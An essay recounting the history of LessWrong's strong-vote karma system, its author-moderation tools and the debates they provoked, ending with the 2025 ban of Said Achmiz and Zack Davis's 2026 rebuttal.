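Some users worried more about who would use strong votes than about who had them. The team hoped that good faith and the small nuisance of holding down a button would keep people from strong-voting everything. A critic replied that this rewarded people who ignored the unwritten limit with more influence than those who respected it. The critic wanted the team to change the incentives, for instance by telling everyone to use strong votes as freely as they liked.

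A team member agreed that it would be unfair to punish people for using an option the site gave them. In July 2018 the team said it would probably weaken a person's strong votes the more often they used them, but the scale jimrandomh published includes no such limit.

Another user pointed out that somebody could arrive after a discussion had ended and overturn its scores with a couple of strong votes. The site relies mostly on people to guard against deliberate abuse. The FAQ bans fake accounts and mass voting, though it says the line between mass downvoting and downvoting a lot is blurry. Moderators can cancel a user's past votes, remove the right to vote, and look up who voted on what. The team says these lookups are rare, and that usually one moderator checks and reports back so that the others don't see the votes.

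Strong votes also made scores harder to interpret. One user had assumed that a post with 100 points had 20 to 50 supporters, but after the change thought it might have as few as 10. The team added a vote count that appears when a reader hovers over the score. It didn't want the number of voters to become authors' main goal, because that tends to reward clickbait. It also tried showing upvotes and downvotes separately, but the person testing this felt bad at every visible downvote, and the team kept the single count.

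A comment's score could also depend more on its author than on its readers. At first the site automatically gave each new comment a strong upvote from its own author, so a veteran's comment started well ahead of a newcomer's. On 1 July 2018 the team changed this to a normal upvote but kept the strong upvote for posts.

The loss of anonymity was harder to fix. If two people are arguing and one comment suddenly drops by 9 points, its author can often guess who cast the vote. One high-karma user said this made them reluctant to use their powerful vote, so having it felt like a disadvantage. They suggested capping strong votes at about 5 points. Team members discussed adding random noise to scores, attaching names to strong votes and making all votes public. They held off to gather more data, and the published maximum for a strong vote is still 16 points.

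### The same argument on the EA Forum

The EA Forum adopted weighted voting along with LessWrong's code, and in 2025 its users held a debate and poll on whether vote power should rise with karma. The user who started it feared groupthink, since people with popular views earn karma and can then use their heavier votes to reward similar views and downvote others.

One participant described how weighting votes by karma could compound a group's advantage. In the example, 67 users upvote only each other, and another 33 do the same. If vote weight rose in direct proportion to karma, the larger group's advantage would grow from fourfold to eightfold to sixteenfold as its members raised each other's karma. The participant admitted that the real scale was much flatter, but still preferred to base vote weight on how many different people had upvoted a user.

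Another participant gave an example that doesn't depend on feedback. Three people strongly downvote a comment, with votes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine people give it normal upvotes worth 2 points each. The comment ends up at −6, and the forum may hide it, although three-quarters of the voters upvoted it. The participant suggested counting no more than a third of the votes on either side as strong when determining whether to hide something. The three downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would have a score of +5.

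Defenders replied that the system helped keep moderation manageable, and that when they saw a post below zero they usually agreed with the score. A sceptic answered that volunteers moderate a busier Reddit forum about Excel without such a system. Others pointed out that Habryka, one of the sharpest critics of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had the second-highest karma on the forum, which is evidence against the idea that the system silences dissent.

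Habryka's case is decent evidence against the strongest version of the groupthink charge. The defenders' agreement with the downvotes is weaker evidence, because established members tend to agree with each other whether or not the votes are fair. Most people who commented with a position in the poll favoured some scaling, but one opponent pointed out that users put off by the karma system had likely left already. This opponent also said they had lost voting power because critics of their views had gone back and downvoted their older posts. Nobody in the debate had data to settle the matter, such as a comparison with a part of the forum where all votes were equal, though one participant proposed something similar.

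### The annual review

All these votes come soon after a post appears, when it is too early to know whether anyone will still find it useful in a year. In late 2019 the team began an annual review, in which users look back at older posts and pick the best. The first review covered posts from 2018.

Ordinary votes didn't suit the 2018 Review because they gave each person too few ways to distinguish a good post from a great one. The team's first idea was to have users with at least 1,000 karma rate posts from 1 to 10. Pace (2019), in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, proposed a system in which each extra vote for the same post takes more points than the last. In the standard form, one vote takes 1 point, two take 4 in total and three take 9. Someone with 100 points could cast ten votes for a single post or one vote each for a hundred posts, so they have to decide how much they care about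 each post.

The team published the results in January 2020 and later printed about 40 of the top posts as a set of books. LessWrong's *Site Meta*, an index of posts about the site, lists further reviews up to the review of 2023 posts, which started in December 2024. The team offered prizes for some later rounds.

The review is the closest LessWrong has come to the step missing from Habryka's comparison with physics, in which someone checks a result before it enters the textbook. The delay helps, and so does the invitation to criticise posts, which Arnold repeated during the first review. But the site's own users still do the checking, and a threshold of 1,000 karma would favour the people whose votes counted most the first time.

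### Sorting and voting since 2020

Since June 2022, readers of new comment threads have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. Agreement votes don't affect karma or ranking, so a reader can upvote a well-argued comment and still show that they disagree with it.

The frontpage also began to vary by reader. Readers can filter posts by subject, and in June 2024 the team made a tab with personalised recommendations the default for logged-in users. In *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, a developer recalled that an early version kept showing people the most clickbaity posts. The team rotated the posts more often and required half the recommendations to be more than a year old, with only 20% from the past month. People clicked less, but the developer still thought the change was obviously right. In May 2025 the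 team began testing a continuous feed.

Downvotes once only lowered a user's karma and made a comment less visible. The site now also automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post and comment.

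## Authors moderating the replies to their own posts

The LessWrong team wanted authors to be able to set their own standards, in addition to the common standard that votes and rate limits apply to everyone. In the 2017 plan, Habryka proposed letting trusted authors moderate the comments on their own posts, alongside a corps of site moderators nicknamed the Sunshine Regiment. He hoped this would make life easier for the best authors and create some competition between styles of moderation.

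### The tools of February 2018

Habryka announced the tools in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018). Users would be able to moderate their personal blogposts once they had 100 karma, and all their posts, including frontpage and curated ones, once they had 2,000. The higher threshold was a compromise between two concerns. The team thought the frontpage should reflect the whole community and not just its most active authors, but if authors lost control of the comments whenever a moderator promoted their post, promotion would feel like a punishment. Habryka expected to raise the threshold once the team had imported karma from old LessWrong.

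An author had to choose one of three moderation styles before moderating anything. Easy Going authors deleted only obvious spam and trolling, Norm Enforcing authors tried to enforce particular rules, and Reign of Terror authors deleted anything they judged annoying or counterproductive. Authors could also write their own guidelines, which appeared above the comments and below the box for writing a new comment.

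An author could delete a single comment, with or without a public notice giving the reason. They could also delete a comment and all its replies without leaving a trace, or ban a user from one post or from all of their posts. When an author deleted someone's comment, the site sent that person the text.

One commenter saw no point in debating the policy on its merits, because Yudkowsky had made blocking and traceless deletion a condition of taking part. The commenter also found the karma thresholds suspiciously convenient, since they gave Yudkowsky these powers over his promoted posts but excluded most other frontpage authors. The commenter wrote that the deal was probably worth making, but that the team shouldn't pretend it was a matter of principle.

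Habryka confirmed much of this. Yudkowsky was happy to cross-post his writing only if he could delete comments, and this had been "a big consideration". But Habryka had already wanted authors to moderate their personal pages before he first spoke to Yudkowsky about the new site, and Yudkowsky hadn't asked for the same power over frontpage posts. Yudkowsky did request traceless deletion, and Habryka doubted the team would have built it in that form without him, although it was also useful against spam. The user who had flooded old LessWrong with fake accounts had left more than 100 comments on a single post, and nobody wanted to scroll past a deletion notice for each one.

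### Arnold's Public Archipelago

Arnold gave the fuller argument a week later, in *Meta-tations on Moderation* (2018). Like Habryka, he worried that much of the community's recent progress was hard to find, and some of it was in private Google Docs or conversations that nobody had written down. He admitted that if he hadn't been working on LessWrong, he would have preferred to discuss his own ideas on Facebook, where a few people he respected would help him improve them. On LessWrong, commenters tended to attack parts of the argument that didn't matter, or reopen questions that the author wanted to take as settled.

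Arnold thought that losing intelligent people because a site is pedantic or frustrating was a bigger danger than authors abusing their power to delete criticism, and harder to notice. Authors who can't have the conversation they want will have it somewhere else, where their critics can't comment either. He also thought that discouraging ideas did more harm than discouraging criticism, because ideas are harder to produce.

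No single set of rules would suit everyone, so Arnold borrowed a thought experiment from Alexander. Factions are fighting over how to run a country when someone discovers an archipelago of empty islands, and each faction sails off to found the society it wants. Ten people on an island can try something that 100 people would never agree to. In Arnold's Public Archipelago, each author sets the rules for their own posts, but everyone can read all the discussions and build on them. He imagined posts where commenters had to justify every claim to a stranger, accept certain premises for the sake of argument, or write only in verse.

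An author who bans people for missing the basics may be wrong about the basics. Arnold replied to this objection that people don't have to discuss a post in its own comment section, because a banned critic can write a separate post, which will find readers if it is good. He cited Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, which was one of the most upvoted posts in LessWrong's history. Arnold also promised that moderators would talk to any author who deleted even slight disagreement, and might take away that author's moderation powers.

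Arnold also cited Karnofsky, who had published his organisation's reasoning for nearly a decade and could hardly think of a case where a comment from an unexpected source had changed its views. Most of the useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people. This is good evidence about what authors learn from strangers' comments, but it doesn't cover what other readers learn from them.

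### The case for leaving critics alone

The critics of author moderation worried mainly about those other readers. Achmiz argued that after reading a convincing new idea, he first wants to know what other people think of it. They may know more than he does or have spotted a mistake he missed, and he can learn from how the author answers them. Wikipedia and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put major criticisms on the same page as the idea for this reason. Achmiz wanted serious critics to get visibility in proportion to the work they were criticising.

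Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong author, raised a different problem in 2025, in a new thread under the 2018 announcement. Dai argued that author moderation makes people judge their own critics when they are most likely to be biased. Distrusting even their own judgment, Dai had resolved to delete only obvious spam. Dai thought a ban also discourages people other than its target, makes the remaining criticism harder to find, and hides the fact that the author is ignoring someone. Dai asked what authors would gain from bans that had none of these effects.

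Habryka answered that authors attract the readers, usually by doing good work, and shouldn't have to share that audience with whoever turns up. Critics can write their own posts, and LessWrong automatically links to these from the post they criticise. The links help, but many useful criticisms are only a sentence long, and someone who notices a wrong number or a missing case is unlikely to write a separate post about it. Arnold had also conceded that readers of the original post might think a controversial idea was more widely accepted than it was.

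Achmiz also disputed Arnold's claim that Yudkowsky had always moderated in something like the Reign of Terror style. Achmiz pointed to the comments from 2007 to 2009, when Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences. Comments much harsher than the new site allowed were still there, and Yudkowsky had answered many of them. Achmiz believed that Yudkowsky's writing had since become worse for lack of such criticism. Another reader thought that Yudkowsky had simply used his best ideas first, and that few writers keep matching their greatest work.

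The old threads are good evidence that harsh comments didn't stop Yudkowsky from writing the Sequences, but weaker evidence about authors in general, because people discouraged from posting by such comments left no threads to examine. One commenter told Achmiz that he didn't understand authors' incentives because he never wrote posts. Achmiz replied that he had high standards for adding to the flood of words online, and that good criticism was a contribution in itself.

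### The moderation log and the ignore button

Achmiz's most practical demand was a public log of every deletion and ban, which he called the minimum acceptable form of accountability. He cited Alexander's blog, which openly operated as a Reign of Terror but kept a public register of bans and marked warnings in red where they occurred. Habryka hadn't considered this and liked the idea. One commenter worried that a log would help banned users learn to evade detection, and suggested publishing entries after a delay.

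Another person doubted that people reading a post would check a central log. Habryka compared the log to financial accounts, which people consult when they suspect something has gone wrong. Achmiz suggested flagging each affected post, with a link to the relevant log entries.

The team added the moderation log in June 2018. It didn't require authors to give reasons, because Arnold thought writing them was stressful, unpaid work that would fall hardest on popular authors. In 2025 a user noticed that the log showed only ten deleted comments and omitted some bans the user remembered seeing. A recent update had accidentally removed the buttons for loading more entries, and a team member promised to restore them. The episode supports the doubts that many people look at the log.

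In the 2025 thread, Achmiz also proposed replacing bans with an ignore button, which GreaterWrong already had. GreaterWrong's button collapsed the ignored person's comments for the user who clicked it, while everyone else could still read and answer them.

Pace thought this would make group conversation awkward, because other people would take up the ignored person's points and the author would end up dealing with them anyway. Achmiz answered that comments on LessWrong already branch into separate threads, so an author can skip a whole branch. Dai suggested marking muted comments and their replies so readers could see the author wasn't taking part. Habryka said the team had sketched a second comment section at the bottom of the page for this purpose, but every version felt awkward and confusing.

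The two sides wanted to solve different problems. An ignore button is enough for an author who only wants to avoid reading someone, but Habryka thought that people who write good posts should also have some say over the culture of the discussion, which means controlling what other people read there.

Habryka also believed, with about 85% confidence, that bad commenters had driven away many more good critics than the threat of bans had. He based this on hundreds of interviews with users and conversations with people who had chosen to post elsewhere. Achmiz said Habryka couldn't possibly know this, since some of the people driven away had never posted. Habryka had more evidence than anyone else in the argument, but others couldn't check it.

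### Stricter rules in 2023

In April 2023 Arnold announced stricter moderation of the whole site in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023). Interest in AI was bringing in many new users, few of whom knew the site's standards. New users' comments would now stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and people would need a small amount of karma to vote. Arnold compared a first post to a university admissions essay. He acknowledged that there was "something sketchy" about rejecting criticism, and the team later made rejected posts public so that people could check its decisions.

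The same month, a long-running conflict between Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, a popular author, escalated. Sabien had banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts, then published *Killing Socrates*, which Arnold considered a thinly veiled attack on Achmiz. Because of the ban, Achmiz couldn't reply there. Arnold still supported author bans, but proposed that posts meant to change the norms of the whole site be open to every commenter. In doing so, he conceded the critics' point that a ban can distort a debate.

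Arnold wrote that Sabien and Achmiz were probably the two most complained-about users since the relaunch. He suspended both until they negotiated a settlement with the moderators. For three months, Achmiz could leave only three comments per post per week.

### Why Habryka banned Achmiz

In mid-2025 Habryka wrote that, as an ordinary author, he would almost certainly ban Achmiz from his own posts, but that Achmiz contributed too much elsewhere for a site-wide ban to make sense. On 22 August he banned Achmiz from the site for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka wrote that he had spent about 100 hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to get Achmiz to comment differently.

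When Habryka asked people about LessWrong's culture, more than half the time they gave one of two answers. Some valued it as a place that forced them to get their arguments together. Others found posting unrewarding, because commenters would tear apart some minor point and treat the author as stupid. Habryka thought both were right, and that Achmiz's comments were often the reason for both impressions. He feared that LessWrong could become like LinkedIn, where people only praise each other, and he credited Achmiz with helping to prevent that. But he was more worried about a culture of sneering, in which people enjoy tearing things down without building anything.

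In a typical exchange, as Habryka described it, Achmiz asks a short question that seems to accuse the author of something or makes the author look negligent if they don't answer. The author writes a long reply, and Achmiz dismisses it as inadequate. When someone asks what standard he is applying, he denies that he is judging anyone. Habryka guessed that a good answer takes about five times as long to write as the question. A persistent critic can therefore wear down almost any author, however good their work is.

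Habryka gave two further reasons for a severe penalty. He suspected that by the third or fourth reply, most of the votes came from moderators and a few very active users with strong votes, so authors got a false idea of what the site's users thought of them. He admitted he hadn't looked at the voting data. The second reason came from the economics of crime. If someone gains g from an offence and has a probability p of getting caught, the penalty has to be greater than g/p to deter them, so a one in ten chance of getting caught requires a penalty of more than ten times the gain. Habryka argued that since veiled aggression is hard to prove, moderators should punish it more heavily when they do prove it. The weakness of this argument is that moderators can also easily misjudge cases that are hard to prove.

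Habryka didn't think authors could simply ignore Achmiz. In 2020 Achmiz had written that if an author doesn't answer a simple request for a definition or an example, readers should assume the author is ignorant. The moderators had told him that authors had no obligation to answer, and they encouraged authors to ban him from their posts if they wanted to. By Habryka's account, Achmiz then said that anyone who used these bans must be acting in bad faith. This led to the 2023 rate limit, and after a few months of better behaviour he did it again.

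Habryka considered appointing a panel of judges but thought its members would have too little at stake to do the job well, so he preferred to take personal responsibility. People who wanted to overrule him could try to persuade Yudkowsky to choose another head moderator, or persuade the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, to replace him as chief executive.

Achmiz had two weeks to respond under the announcement. He objected that Habryka described a disagreement about how to run a forum as if it were a failure to learn. Shortly before the ban, he had also argued that the moderators caused most of the disruption, and that if they had left his questions alone, someone would have answered them and the discussion would have moved on.

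### Davis's reply

In May 2026, Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts, published an 18,000-word reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. Davis argued that the two experiences of LessWrong that Habryka described can't be separated, because the site can only force people to work out their arguments if commenters point out mistakes, including small ones. Davis also noted that in Habryka's summary of the complaints, nobody says the comments were wrong.

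Davis thought the ban broke two of the relaunch's promises. Salamon had wanted to bring a scattered community back into a single conversation, and Arnold had promised that people with different standards could share a site. Anyone who disliked Achmiz could already ban him from their own posts, and eight users had done so. Habryka answered that Achmiz kept criticising those authors on his shortform, a page for short posts of his own. Davis went through the comments and found them reasonable. In one, Achmiz had posted a reply he had finished writing before he discovered he was banned.

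On the burden of answering questions, Davis argued that an honest author benefits when a question exposes a real flaw, and that readers can downvote bad questions. Davis also accused Habryka of misrepresenting the 2020 comment. On the same day as that comment, Achmiz had clarified that someone else could supply the missing answer, and that it didn't have to be in a reply on LessWrong. In 2023 he had told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought was bad, including his own.

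Davis also checked Habryka's claim that many top authors cited Achmiz as a main reason for not posting. Habryka had named several of them in June 2025, including Alexander, who told Davis he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Habryka said he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz in about 2019. Alexander didn't remember the conversation but basically trusted Habryka's account. Habryka had also named Jacob Falkovich, who wrote in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

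One of Habryka's main examples was Benjamin Hoffman's argument with Achmiz, but Hoffman denied in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that it was a major reason he had left. He gave more weight to how the moderators handled his dispute with Sabien. Davis found several authors who disliked Achmiz's comments, including Sabien, who had withheld a post because of Achmiz. But Davis thought Sabien was the only clear example of what Habryka had claimed. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

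These checks seriously weaken the claim about top authors. They don't show whether Achmiz discouraged less prominent people, because Davis had no list of them and couldn't ask them.

Davis's explanation of the moderators' motives is more speculative. The moderators had accused Achmiz of passive aggression, but when Davis called some people's complaints "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that such language could lead to a ban. Davis concluded that the real offence was thinking badly of the wrong people. A simpler explanation is that Habryka disliked both veiled and open contempt, although this fits poorly with his statement that LessWrong has no norm against expressing negative judgments.

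Davis's stronger example was the treatment of a post asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed it from the site's listings and turned it into a comment on the ban announcement, because he didn't want the same argument restarting in many places. Davis looked through 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case. Habryka had told users that they could write posts disagreeing with moderators' decisions, so unlisting the post was at least a poor way of keeping his word.

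Graves, who sits on Lightcone's board, replied that the team had never rejected the site's founding values. He said the team thought bad manners did some harm, while Achmiz and Davis seemed to think they did none. Graves compared LessWrong to the early Royal Society, whose members cared about courtesy because they wanted people to keep coming to meetings and supplying data. He had earlier told Achmiz that if Graves had left the moderation team at the start of LessWrong 2.0, the other moderators would probably have banned Achmiz years sooner.

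### The current rules

By May 2026, according to Davis, authors needed only 50 karma to ban people from their personal blogposts, down from the 100 announced in 2018, but still needed 2,000 for frontpage posts. Neither Habryka nor Davis gave figures for how often authors across the site delete comments or ban users. Despite the many complaints about Achmiz, only eight authors imposed a ban, which suggests that most authors rarely use the power. It could also mean that they are reluctant to use it in public, as some of the moderators believed. Davis knew of nobody the team had punished or warned for banning too many people.
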